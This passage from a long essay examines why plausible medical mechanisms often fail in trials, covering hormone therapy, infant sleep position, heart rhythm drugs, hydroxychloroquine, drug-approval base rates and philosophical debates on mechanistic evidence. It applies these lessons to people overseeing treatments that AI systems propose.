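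In February 2026 the FDA approved the new labels for a first group of six products. In its announcement, the agency also cited randomised studies in which women who started hormones within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and lower mortality from all causes. That claim is broader than anything in the 2002 results, but it does not extend to preventing heart attacks, and the label changes don't add heart disease prevention as a use.

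Taking hormones to prevent chronic disease is a different decision from taking them to treat menopausal symptoms. A woman with no symptoms who takes hormones to avoid a heart attack gains nothing if they don't prevent one, and she still bears the added risk of stroke and clots. A woman of 51 whose hot flushes keep her awake gets relief she can feel, and may sensibly accept a risk of a few extra cases of disease per 10,000 women per year in return. OPB reports that prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 in all age groups, including younger women with menopausal symptoms. By 2020 only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription, although the FDA cites research suggesting that roughly a third of women around that age have moderate to severe hot flushes or night sweats. Some of those women probably went without a useful treatment because doctors and patients applied the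 results of a prevention trial to the treatment of symptoms.

### Babies on their fronts

For decades, many doctors and childcare manuals advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose manual sold tens of millions of copies, recommended this in the 1950s because he thought a baby who vomits while lying on its back is more likely to choke.

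Babies do bring up milk, and it seems obvious that milk will run out of the mouth of a baby lying face down. The weak step in the argument was the assumption that milk in the throat of a baby lying on its back would get into the lungs. In that position, the windpipe is above the gullet, so milk that comes up tends to run back down, away from the airway. Healthy babies also swallow or cough to clear it. No one had shown that babies on their backs choked more often.

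The advice also left out sudden infant death, in which an apparently healthy baby dies in its sleep without explanation. Researchers compared babies who had died this way with similar babies who had not, and found that far more of those who died had been sleeping on their fronts. The exact mechanism is still uncertain, but breathing exhaled air trapped in bedding, overheating and difficulty waking may all contribute.

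There was no randomised trial, so this case doesn't meet the definition of a medical reversal. The comparisons could have had the kind of bias that misled doctors about hormones, but studies in different countries agreed. When health campaigns in the early 1990s told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, sudden infant deaths fell by half or more in several countries, without a matching rise in choking. Some of the fall may be due to other advice given at the same time, such as not smoking near the baby. The fall is still strong outcome evidence, and parents could act on it without knowing why front sleeping was dangerous.

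### How the reasoning fails

In the simplest failure, the reasoner correctly describes one pathway from the intervention to the outcome but misses another that has the opposite effect. This probably happened with the rhythm drugs. Research on the known pathway won't necessarily reveal the other one.

A surrogate can also fail to track the outcome even when a drug changes the surrogate as intended. In the CAST trial, the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, but deaths rose. Beta-blockers barely changed the number of extra beats yet saved lives, so an overseer who judged both treatments by heart recordings would have chosen the wrong one.

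Sometimes the body compensates for an intervention's effect. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson give the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy that in laboratory tests activates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. People who take it should therefore have lower levels of certain sex hormones, but a clinical study found no such fall, presumably because some other process made up the difference. Households can compensate too. A food programme for young children and mothers in Tamil Nadu, India, was followed by a fall of at least a third in severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect, partly because families often used the extra food to replace what other members would have eaten.

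The same intervention can have opposite effects in different patients. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery in the brain, but may harm those whose artery has burst. Doctors understand this difference and can check for it with a scan, but with other interventions they often can't. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. For example, some epilepsy drugs can cause seizures.

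Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, in people without structural heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied the CAST result too broadly, and that some patients with stable coronary disease may be able to take the drug safely. In one comparison of patients with both conditions, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3% of matched patients on another class of rhythm drug. But doctors chose who received which drug, as they did in the early studies of hormones, so the difference may not be due to the drugs. Karakasis and colleagues say such results are not a reason to change practice.

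Finally, an intervention can work as intended but cause unforeseen harm elsewhere. Thalidomide relieved morning sickness and caused severe birth defects. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients in ordinary use. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson think doctors should have suspected this danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers. Better reasoning about mechanisms might have prevented those deaths. Unforeseen effects are occasionally welcome. Researchers were testing sildenafil, now sold as Viagra, for angina when they discovered that it caused erections.

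### Five links at 90%

A mechanism with many steps can be doubtful even when each step is likely to hold. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure of each of five steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If there is also a 25% chance that an unknown pathway cancels the benefit, the chance of a benefit drops to about 44%.

The links in a mechanism are rarely independent, and Howick warns against assuming that they are. To find the chance that the whole chain holds, one multiplies the chance of the first link by the chance of the second given that the first holds, and so on. If five links each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how the links are related.

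The chance that all five links hold reaches 90% if they always hold or fail together, for instance because they all depend on one theory of the disease. In that case, five supporting arguments are worth little more than one, since a single mistake would undermine them all. The chance falls to 50% if no two links ever fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up.

Compensation can also make a prediction less reliable, because a link that looks 90% certain in isolated cells may be only 60% certain in a whole body that reacts to the earlier steps. If the other four links stay at 90%, the chance that all five hold drops to 39%.

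Every step in a mechanism can be real and the overall effect can still be very small. The invented tablet described earlier lowers protein P to prevent strokes. Suppose it halves P, P accounts for a fifth of the stiffness in people's arteries, and stiffness accounts for a quarter of strokes. If the effects are proportional, the tablet prevents 2.5% of strokes (1/2 × 1/5 × 1/4). A trial with thousands of participants would probably not detect an effect that small.

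These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the chance of an unknown pathway. They also give the chance that one causal chain holds, which differs from the chance that the drug works, as the beta-blocker example shows.

### When confidence grows faster than accuracy

Learning more about a mechanism usually makes the prediction somewhat better, but it can make the person predicting much more confident. Suppose a mechanism has five independent links, and further experiments raise the probability of each from 80% to 95%. The chance that all five hold rises from 33% to 77%. If the experiments don't reduce the one-in-four chance of an unknown opposing pathway, the real chance of benefit rises only from 25% to 58%. Someone who ignores that pathway is overconfident by 8 percentage points before the experiments and by 19 afterwards.

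The philosopher Miriam Solomon points out that accounts of mechanisms tend to look complete when they are not. An explanation that runs smoothly from tablet to artery to stroke gives no sign that a pathway is missing. Howick describes a published chart of human metabolism with 49 explanatory notes, some of which mark the order or the occurrence of a step as unknown. A short explanation of why a drug should work will usually leave such notes out. Howick argues that partial knowledge gives a treatment an "aura of acceptability", which leads doctors to use it more widely and so does more damage if the treatment is harmful. An AI system has a similar problem, because reading more papers strengthens its account of the links that researchers have studied but does much less to reveal a pathway that none of them noticed.

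Parkkinen and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the rhythm drugs, arguing that doctors paid too little attention to mechanisms (quoted in Sung and Holman's 2023 paper, *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*). On this view, there was never much reason to think that suppressing irregular rhythms would reduce deaths, and a proper review of the mechanism would have shown this. Sung and Holman observe that once the outcome is known, each side reads the case as supporting its own position.

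Parkkinen and colleagues have a point, because some experts did have doubts at the time. Leefmann, drawing on Holman's history of the case, reports that the cardiologist Bernard Lown thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed, even though he promoted the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death. The FDA and drug companies held a conference on whether trials should measure deaths or could measure extra beats instead. Its chairman had company support and repeatedly headed off critical discussion. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing them didn't guarantee a benefit. Companies then promoted the theory to doctors, many of whom would have had no way to know that the experts disagreed.

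## How often do promising new ideas work when first tested?

About one in fifteen drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. That record is a better guide to an untested AI proposal than counts of reversed practices, because those practices had already been in use for years. A drug entering its first trial has a mechanism, some encouraging laboratory results and a team that believes in it, but nobody knows yet how patients who take it will do.

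Drugs entering Phase 1 trials are an imperfect comparison for AI-proposed treatments, because an AI system can propose a treatment from published papers alone. Such a proposal still has to pass the cell and animal tests that normally come before Phase 1.

### From first human trial to approval

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023, using data from Citeline, a company that tracks drugs in development. The table's last column applies those rates to 1,000 drugs.

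| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

Phase 2 is the first real test of most mechanisms in patients, and it has the lowest pass rate. Nearly half of the drugs that pass it then fail in Phase 3. An old drug with a new use could skip much of Phase 1 because doctors already know its common side effects. If it did as well as the average drug from Phase 2 onward, its chance of approval would be about 14%.

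Other estimates of the overall success rate are higher than Citeline's 6.7%. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 10%. A 2026 essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences gives a rate of 13%, unchanged for decades, but Citeline's rate has fallen from 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The decline may have stopped, since *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before.

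The estimates differ partly because they cover different drugs and years. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of 25 publications, found sample sizes from 58 to 21,143 drug candidates. For an overseer, the disease matters more than whether the overall success rate is 7% or 13%. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer paper behind the figures in the table, gives success rates of 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

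A useful drug can also fail to win approval. Norstella notes that companies drop many drugs because a rival is ahead and the investment won't pay. Regulators also approve some drugs on surrogate outcomes, and a few of those may not help patients. So 6.7% measures how often a drug becomes a product, which is only roughly how often the idea behind it was right. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that drugs discovered with AI's help have passed Phase 1 unusually often but Phase 2 at about the usual rate, so AI has not obviously made the ideas behind drugs right more often.

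### From animals to people

Many treatments never reach Phase 1. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) draws on 122 systematic reviews that compared animal and human results, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and 5% had been approved.

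The same paper reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, which seems to conflict with the 5%. The agreement is probably this high because the standard for a positive human result was low. Ineichen and colleagues included pilot studies and case series, and accepted secondary outcomes as well as primary ones. A treatment can meet that standard and still fail a large trial. The 86% also leaves out every treatment that nobody tried in people.

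Some of the reviews show how animal results can mislead. Researchers often test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, whereas the typical stroke patient is old and has several other illnesses. In cardiac arrest studies, animals received the drug about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while human patients received it after about 19.4 minutes. A virus designed to kill cancer cells produced tumour regression rates of 80% to 100% in animals but 0% to 24% in people. Only 1% of treatments for diseases of the circulation, a group that includes stroke, had been approved. The figure for cancer was 20%, but that was only 3 of 15 treatments.

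A newer review of treatments for acute injuries found similar results. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) followed up 1,257 studies in small rodents, 251 of which (20%) had led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes the reviewers could classify, three won approval as new drugs for the use tested in animals, another four did so with caveats, and 29 had approval for something else.

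The limits of animal experiments don't fully explain these numbers. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review that argues for replacing animal experiments, acknowledges that drugs also miss approval because of money, manufacturing trouble or badly designed trials. But it counts a drug that turns out to be ineffective or toxic in people as a failed prediction from animals, which seems fair.

### Better and worse mechanisms

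These averages include both mechanisms with strong support and mechanisms with hardly any. For the heart rhythm drugs, the weak link in the mechanism was the last one, from extra heartbeats to death. Researchers can sometimes use human genetics to test such a link before anyone makes a drug.

The invented tablet is meant to prevent strokes by lowering protein P. Suppose some people inherit a gene variant that makes their livers produce less P. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so the carriers are a little like people randomly assigned to low P for life in a trial. If they have fewer strokes than other people, lowering P probably helps. If they have just as many, the tablet is probably useless, however well it lowers P.

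Minikel and colleagues compared drug development programmes with and without support from known links between genes and diseases. They examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, all from programmes added to an industry database since 2000. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. When the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause, they were 3.7 times as likely. In most fields the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, which makes sense because those phases test for benefit.

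The quality of the genetic evidence also matters. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) reports that targets were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval when the evidence was a probably harmful variant in the protein-coding part of the gene, and 1.57 times as likely when it was data linking a variant to molecular changes such as gene activity.

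Most drugs with genetic support still fail. Minikel and colleagues found such support for about 5% of the programmes now in trials. If 6.7% of all drugs succeed, and supported drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, then about 16% of supported drugs succeed, against 6% of the others. An overseer would much prefer a supported drug, but should still expect it to fail.

The ratio also may not hold for new programmes. Researchers discovered most of the genetic support only after the programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) cautions that such backward-looking studies don't show how much choosing targets by genetics would raise the odds of success. King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* by checking whether the genetic evidence predicted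 later successes, and found that Mendelian evidence did.

An AI system that looks for new drug targets has a harder job than one that ranks drugs already in trials. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues list 19 related Mendelian genes, 4 of which (21%) are targets of marketed drugs. Large surveys of the general population linked another 217 genes to the disease before 2020 and 645 more since, but only one gene from the first group and two from the second are targets of marketed drugs. This is partly because companies have taken only about 1% of all genetically supported pairings of gene and disease into human trials. Still, the chance that "a gene linked to the disease" is the target of a marketed drug could be one in five or closer to one in three hundred, and a fluent explanation may not make clear which.

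Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Biotech*, looked for another mark of a good drug target. They used more than 37,000 AI agents to sort the results of 55,984 clinical trials, and their system then compared drugs by where in the body their target genes are active. Drugs aimed at genes specific to certain cell types were 40% more likely to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market, and they had 32% lower rates of adverse events.

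The result fits what went wrong in earlier cases, because a drug whose target exists in only a few cell types has fewer places to set off an unexpected pathway. But a 48% gain would raise a 6.7% chance to only about 10%, and the pattern may partly reflect other factors, such as the diseases these drugs treat. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, the project's own web page, calls the analysis retrospective and describes the system's output as hypotheses that need further testing.

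### Two thousand trials for one disease

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested plausible mechanisms on an unprecedented scale. Inventing a new drug would take years, so they looked for existing drugs that might work against the virus. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (Maziarz and Stencel, 2022) cites a count of 689 randomised trials planned, started or finished within the first 100 days. By 23 December 2020, the main US trial registry listed 2,302 active or planned randomised trials for the disease, including 168 of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug.

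The case for treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine began with laboratory experiments in which the drug kept the virus out of kidney cells from African green monkeys. A small French study and a Chinese trial with 62 patients then gave encouraging results. In the Chinese trial, pneumonia improved in 80.6% of the patients on the drug and 54.8% of the others. The FDA authorised emergency use in March 2020.

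Both studies had serious faults. The French team left out six treated patients, some of whom had gone into intensive care, and reported results from day 6 instead of day 10 as planned. The Chinese team stopped early and reported only one of the doses it had planned to test. But a much larger observational study, with 2,541 patients in Michigan, also found a 66% lower risk of death with the drug. RECOVERY, a large British trial that randomised hospital patients, settled the question. Within 28 days, 27% of those on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 25% of those on usual care.

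Laboratory work later explained the failure. The virus can enter a cell by two routes. In the monkey kidney cells, it depends on an enzyme that works only in acidic surroundings, and hydroxychloroquine makes those surroundings less acidic. Human lung cells have little of that enzyme. The virus enters them using a different enzyme on the cell's surface that doesn't need acid, so the drug doesn't keep it out.

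A few existing drugs worked against Covid-19. In the RECOVERY trial, the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, and two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and baricitinib, also reduced deaths. All three dampen the immune response rather than target the virus. Before the trial, the mechanism gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm from steroids, because damping an excessive immune reaction might save the lungs but might also help the virus to spread. The World Health Organization had advised against giving steroids routinely.

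Maziarz and Stencel blame the false hopes on two things. The first is the number of hypotheses tested. By the usual convention, a trial of a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result. If researchers ran 2,000 trials of such drugs, about 100 would look significant by chance. About half of those would make the drug look harmful, which leaves about 50 false successes.

Maziarz and Stencel also object that the mechanistic evidence was weak. Researchers went straight from monkey kidney cells to patients without knowing how the drug blocked the virus, so they could not tell whether it would do the same in a lung. Choosing a drug for a new use normally takes about two years, and even then the drug rarely succeeds. Maziarz and Stencel cite an analysis of 834 drug candidates in which fewer than 2% reached the market in a different field of medicine from the one they were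 developed for.

They conclude that evidence against a mechanism deserves more trust than evidence for one. This is reasonable, because a drug cannot work by a given route if any step in that route fails. But hydroxychloroquine also affects the immune system, so the lung-cell result did not rule out every way it might have helped. The lung-cell study also appeared in July 2020, too late to guide the FDA's decision. The FDA had withdrawn its authorisation of the drug in June, after RECOVERY announced its result.

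### One thousand candidates, ten that work

A large search will produce mostly false leads if few of the candidates work, even when the screen is quite accurate. Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 drugs for a disease, and 10 of them would help. The screen, which might be a laboratory test or the system's own judgement of plausibility, passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. On average, 8 drugs that work and about 50 that don't would pass.

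The screen passes 8 of the 10 good drugs and about 50 (5%) of the 990 useless ones. Only 8 of the roughly 58 drugs on the final list, or about 14%, would help anyone.

In general, if a share π of the candidates work, the screen catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly passes a share *f* of the rest, then the share of real successes among the drugs that pass is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

With the figures above, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.14. The table shows how the result varies when one part of the example changes.

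| Search | Good drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of the list that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, 10 good | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Same, but the screen catches every good drug | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Same, but the screen wrongly passes only 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 10,000 candidates, still only 10 good | 8 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1,000 candidates, 100 good | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1,000 candidates, 10 good, two independent screens | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

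Getting better at rejecting bad drugs helps a great deal, while getting better at spotting good ones hardly helps. A second screen also helps a great deal if it produces different errors from the first. Testing hydroxychloroquine in human lung cells would have provided such a screen. Repeating the experiment in more monkey kidney cells would have added almost nothing, because every repeat would have had the same flaw.

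AI systems also seem to be weak at rejecting bad candidates. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Gomes (2026) asked AI agents to find the proteins that caused disease in synthetic patient data, where the true causes were known but hidden from the agents. Agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each found 64% of the true causes on average. No agent could reliably identify the misleading proteins, which were correlated with the disease but did not cause it. Because the data were synthetic, the 64% may not carry over to real patients, but the same weakness in a real drug search would fill the list of candidates with false leads.

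A list on which 14% of the drugs work can still be useful to a funder who can afford to test several of them, because screening has raised the chance that a drug works from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. But a doctor who prescribes one drug from the list will usually give the patient something that doesn't work. An AI system can easily add thousands of weak candidates to the search, which makes the list longer and lowers the share of drugs on it that work.

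### Schools and websites

Drugs fail partly because the body is complicated and hard to observe. Education and online software offer a comparison because people in both fields have tested many ideas in randomised trials.

In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, reviewed the results of randomised trials of 90 teaching programmes and practices that the US Institute of Education Sciences had commissioned since 2002. Eleven of the programmes and practices (12%) had positive effects, and the rest had weak effects or none. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) later examined 141 large trials from that institute and a British counterpart, and found that the average programme raised pupils' results by 0.06 standard deviations. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 52nd percentile.

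Software companies can cheaply test a new version of a page by showing it to a random share of their users. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experiments, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School reported in 2017 that about a third of Microsoft's experiments improved what they were meant to improve, a third made no difference and a third made things worse. At the search engines Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

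These rates are similar to those for drugs, but "success" means different things in different fields. A school trial usually compares a new programme with ordinary teaching, which may itself be good, so "no effect" can mean both methods work. Many of the programmes were also already in use, so they resemble established medical practices more than new drugs. A website experiment often measures clicks or sales within a few weeks, which are surrogates for whether the customer is better off. Search engines have low rates partly because their engineers made the easy improvements years ago. An overseer therefore can't use the 12% or 15% from these fields as the base rate for a drug.

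Microsoft's engineers were wrong roughly two times in three, even though they wrote the software, could inspect every line, and had good reasons for each change they proposed. This casts doubt on the idea that the body's complexity explains all of medicine's failures.

Managers can misjudge which ideas are worth testing. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a small change to how the search engine displayed ad headlines. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it went untested for more than six months, until an engineer saw that it would take little work and ran a test. The change raised revenue by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

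## Can a mechanism alone justify acting?

Most promising ideas fail when tested, but a few mechanisms might still be good enough to act on without a trial. Doctors and philosophers hold four main positions on this.

Evidence-based medicine, the movement that made randomised trials the standard for choosing treatments, ranks mechanistic reasoning last, alongside clinical experience and expert opinion, if it includes it at all. According to Fiorentino and Dammann's *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, randomised trials and reviews of them come first, followed by studies that compare people without randomising them. Howick points out that the GRADE rating scheme leaves mechanistic reasoning out. The movement's founders thought that knowledge of biology often misleads doctors unless someone checks it against results in patients.

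Miriam Solomon agrees that a mechanism does nothing to prove that a treatment works, but she thinks reasoning about mechanisms helps people propose treatments. Medicine would have few new treatments to test without such reasoning, so a movement that dismissed it would "bite the hand that feeds it", as *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* quotes her.

Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence, and occasionally as sufficient evidence, if it meets two conditions. First, knowledge of the mechanisms must be "not incomplete", meaning that researchers know which mechanisms link the intervention to the outcome and how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. Second, the reasoner must explicitly allow for complexity and chance. For example, many smokers never get lung cancer, even though the mechanism by which smoking causes it is fairly well understood.

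Russo and Williamson (2007) write in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that "to establish causal claims, scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies", a position philosophers call evidential pluralism. A dependency here is a difference in outcomes between people with and without the supposed cause. Even if more babies are born where there are more storks, the lack of any plausible mechanism is a good reason to think that storks don't bring babies.

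### A goitre that blocks the airway

Howick's best case for acting on a mechanism concerns goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Radiation shrinks goitres and is generally safe. A smaller goitre should let more air through, so Howick concludes that the treatment will improve breathing, at least in the longer term. He reports that researchers insisted on a trial anyway and found, "unsurprisingly", that breathing improved, and he wonders whether the trial was ethical.

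In *Recombinant human thyrotropin-stimulated radioiodine therapy of large nodular goiters facilitates tracheal decompression* (2008), 29 patients were randomly assigned to an injection of thyroid-stimulating hormone or a placebo, and all then received radioactive iodine. A year later, the narrowest part of the windpipe was 31% wider on average in the hormone group, and these patients could breathe in faster. In the 15 placebo patients, neither the windpipe nor lung function changed significantly, although their goitres had shrunk by about a third.

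So the improvement that Howick thought needed no trial did not appear in the patients who had the treatment he describes. This doesn't prove him wrong, because fifteen patients are too few to reveal a modest improvement, and earlier studies without a comparison group had found one. He is probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody could have worked out its size from the mechanics of breathing, and a patient would want to know the size before deciding whether to swallow radioactive iodine.

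The goitre case also rests on more than a mechanism. Studies of patients provided the evidence that the treatment shrinks goitres and seldom does serious harm. Mechanistic reasoning was needed only for one short step, from a smaller lump to easier breathing. With a new drug for liver scarring, it is needed for nearly every step. Howick concedes that there is "much to stand in the way" of mechanistic reasoning this good, because knowledge of the body is limited.

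### One disease, two lessons

Tonelli and Williamson (2020), in *Mechanisms in clinical practice*, think that critics demand too complete an understanding of mechanisms. Their example is ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. People with this inherited disease don't have enough working protein to let chloride through cell surfaces, and their lungs become clogged and infected. In fewer than 5% of patients, the protein reaches the cell surface but works badly there, and ivacaftor makes it work better. These patients improved in trials, even though nobody fully understood how the faulty protein damages the lungs.

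Solomon draws nearly the opposite lesson from cystic fibrosis. She argues that as researchers learned more about the disease, they mostly discovered how complicated it was, which made it harder to predict the effect of any given treatment.

Ivacaftor fits her position, since researchers used a partial mechanism to find the drug and then showed that it worked in a randomised trial with 213 participants. In 2017 the FDA extended the drug's approval to patients with similar mutations whom no randomised trial had included, reasoning that the drug should act on their protein in the same way. Using a mechanism to extend a trial result to similar patients is a much smaller leap than using it to predict the result in the first place.

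But Solomon goes too far in saying that a mechanism provides no evidence at all. Calling it weak evidence would be easier to defend. She writes elsewhere that the more researchers know about mechanisms, the more likely they are to predict accurately which drugs will succeed. If so, a good mechanism raises the probability that a treatment works, and most people would call that evidence. The drug industry's record supports this too, since drugs whose targets have genetic support reach the market more than twice as often as those without it.

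### Childbed fever and aspirin

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, had staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. Most of his colleagues were unconvinced. Semmelweis blamed particles carried from corpses in the dissecting room, but germ theory, which would have explained his results, did not yet exist.

Russo and Williamson cite this episode as support. Doctors also resisted the link between smoking and lung cancer, and the claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, until someone supplied a mechanism. This pattern suggests that scientists want both kinds of evidence in practice. Howick replies that the demand for both was harmful in this episode, because many mothers and babies died while doctors waited for an explanation. Requiring both kinds of evidence may therefore be bad advice even if it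 accurately describes how doctors behave.

Aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone could explain how it worked, is the standard counterexample to Russo and Williamson's view. Howick adds general anaesthesia, which researchers still don't understand well, and deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to suppress the tremors of Parkinson's disease. If Russo and Williamson were right, it seems nobody would have been entitled to say that these treatments worked without understanding how.

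Williamson wrote to Howick that they were talking at cross-purposes. He explained that the thesis requires evidence that some suitable mechanism links the cause to the effect, but doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism's details or predict the benefit from them. The evidence could even come from a randomised trial. On this reading, aspirin is not a counterexample, because long experience of pain relief was good evidence that the drug did something in the body.

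Howick published this reply along with his objections to it. He could not see how evidence of a mechanism helps to establish that a treatment works, unless someone can reason from the mechanism to the effect. He also thought it circular to infer the mechanism from a trial by arguing that the trial found an effect, every effect has a mechanism, and so there is a mechanism. Besides evidence of a mechanism, Williamson had asked for evidence that the cause "makes a difference" to the effect, and Howick took this as an admission that such evidence is enough by itself.

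The last objection depends on unfortunate wording. Fiorentino and Dammann observe that "makes a difference to" sounds like "causes", but Russo and Williamson use it to mean only that two things vary together, which can also happen through bias or chance. Fiorentino and Dammann suggest saying "exposure-outcome evidence" instead.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer. A large, well-run trial makes bias and chance unlikely explanations for its result, so something real probably connects the treatment to the outcome. But if that counts as evidence of a mechanism, one good trial can meet the whole requirement, and evidential pluralism adds little to what evidence-based medicine already requires. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence*, points out that the phrase can refer to a type of evidence or to what the evidence is about. Howick is arguing about the first and Williamson about the second.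 Fiorentino and Dammann, writing as epidemiologists, conclude that evidence of outcomes and evidence of a mechanism are often enough together to establish a cause, but that both aren't always needed. The histories of handwashing and aspirin seem to support this view.

### Prayers for the past

Evidential pluralism does better with a trial whose result nobody believes. In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, Leibovici (2001) used the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with a bloodstream infection between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, years after the patients had recovered or died, he randomised them into two groups and had someone pray for one group's recovery. Deaths were similar in both groups, but the prayer group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays.

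Russo and Williamson can easily reject Leibovici's result, since no mechanism lets a prayer shorten a fever that ended years earlier. Howick thinks one can reject it without mentioning mechanisms. It is unclear whether Leibovici chose his outcomes in advance, and a researcher who measures enough outcomes will find a significant difference in at least one. The median hospital stays also differed by only a day, which a slight bias could explain.

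These are fair criticisms, but they apply to plenty of drug trials that doctors take seriously. Suppose a trial's result is 50 times as probable if the intervention works as if it does nothing. Someone who had given a new antibiotic a 10% chance of working would now put it at about 85%, while someone who had given backward-acting prayer one chance in a million would now put it at one in 20,000. The trial is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the reader already knew about how the world works. Howick grants that mechanistic reasoning may help rule out implausible ideas, and denies only that it is required.

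Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, makes a similar point about homeopathy, whose practitioners often dilute a remedy until no molecule of the original substance is left. The committee's 2010 report called the supposed mechanism scientifically implausible but gave this little weight, because some treatments had worked before anyone understood them. Turner thinks the committee confused not knowing how a treatment works, as was once the case with aspirin, with having strong reasons to think it can't work. Only the second is a serious objection, and it applies to homeopathy, which by the committee's own account would require scientists to rewrite much of chemistry and physics.

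A mechanism is therefore more useful for rejecting a treatment than for approving one, much as Maziarz and Stencel concluded about COVID-19 drugs. But AI systems that already screen their ideas for plausibility will rarely propose anything that basic science rules out.

### Steel and concrete

*Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2014) compares the combination of mechanism and outcome evidence to reinforced concrete. Concrete withstands squeezing but cracks when pulled. Steel bars resist the pull, so a beam made of both is much stronger than one made of either alone.

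A trial measures a treatment's overall effect, including any effect through undiscovered pathways, but a badly run trial can show a difference that the treatment did not cause. Knowing the mechanism makes it more believable that the treatment caused the difference, but can't rule out another pathway with the opposite effect.

In *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, Auker-Howlett and Wilde apply this to hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. Doctors used to treat it with the antiviral drug ribavirin and with interferon, a protein the body makes to fight viruses. The body clears injected interferon quickly. Even with three injections a week, patients had too little in their blood to be useful for about two days of every week, while the virus multiplied rapidly.

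Chemists dealt with this by attaching a long polymer to the interferon. The larger molecule leaves through the kidneys more slowly and resists the enzymes that would break it down, so it can stay in the blood for up to a week. But the polymer can also stop interferon from fitting the receptor on the cell, which would make each molecule less active. Specialists thought the net effect on how well the drug works was "difficult, if not impossible to predict".

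A review of 27 randomised trials found that the new version cleared the virus from significantly more patients. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate, though they judged every trial to be at high risk of bias and the only blinded trial found no advantage. Auker-Howlett and Wilde argue that the mechanism and the trials together could justify the switch, though neither could alone. The trials suggested that the longer stay in the blood outweighed the weaker binding, and the mechanism made it less likely that bias had produced the whole difference.

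This argument is reasonable for doctors who had to choose a treatment from the evidence they had. But it doesn't show that a mechanism can replace a good trial, since a few more blinded trials would have addressed the worry about bias more directly. The trials also measured virus in the blood as a surrogate for liver failure and cancer.

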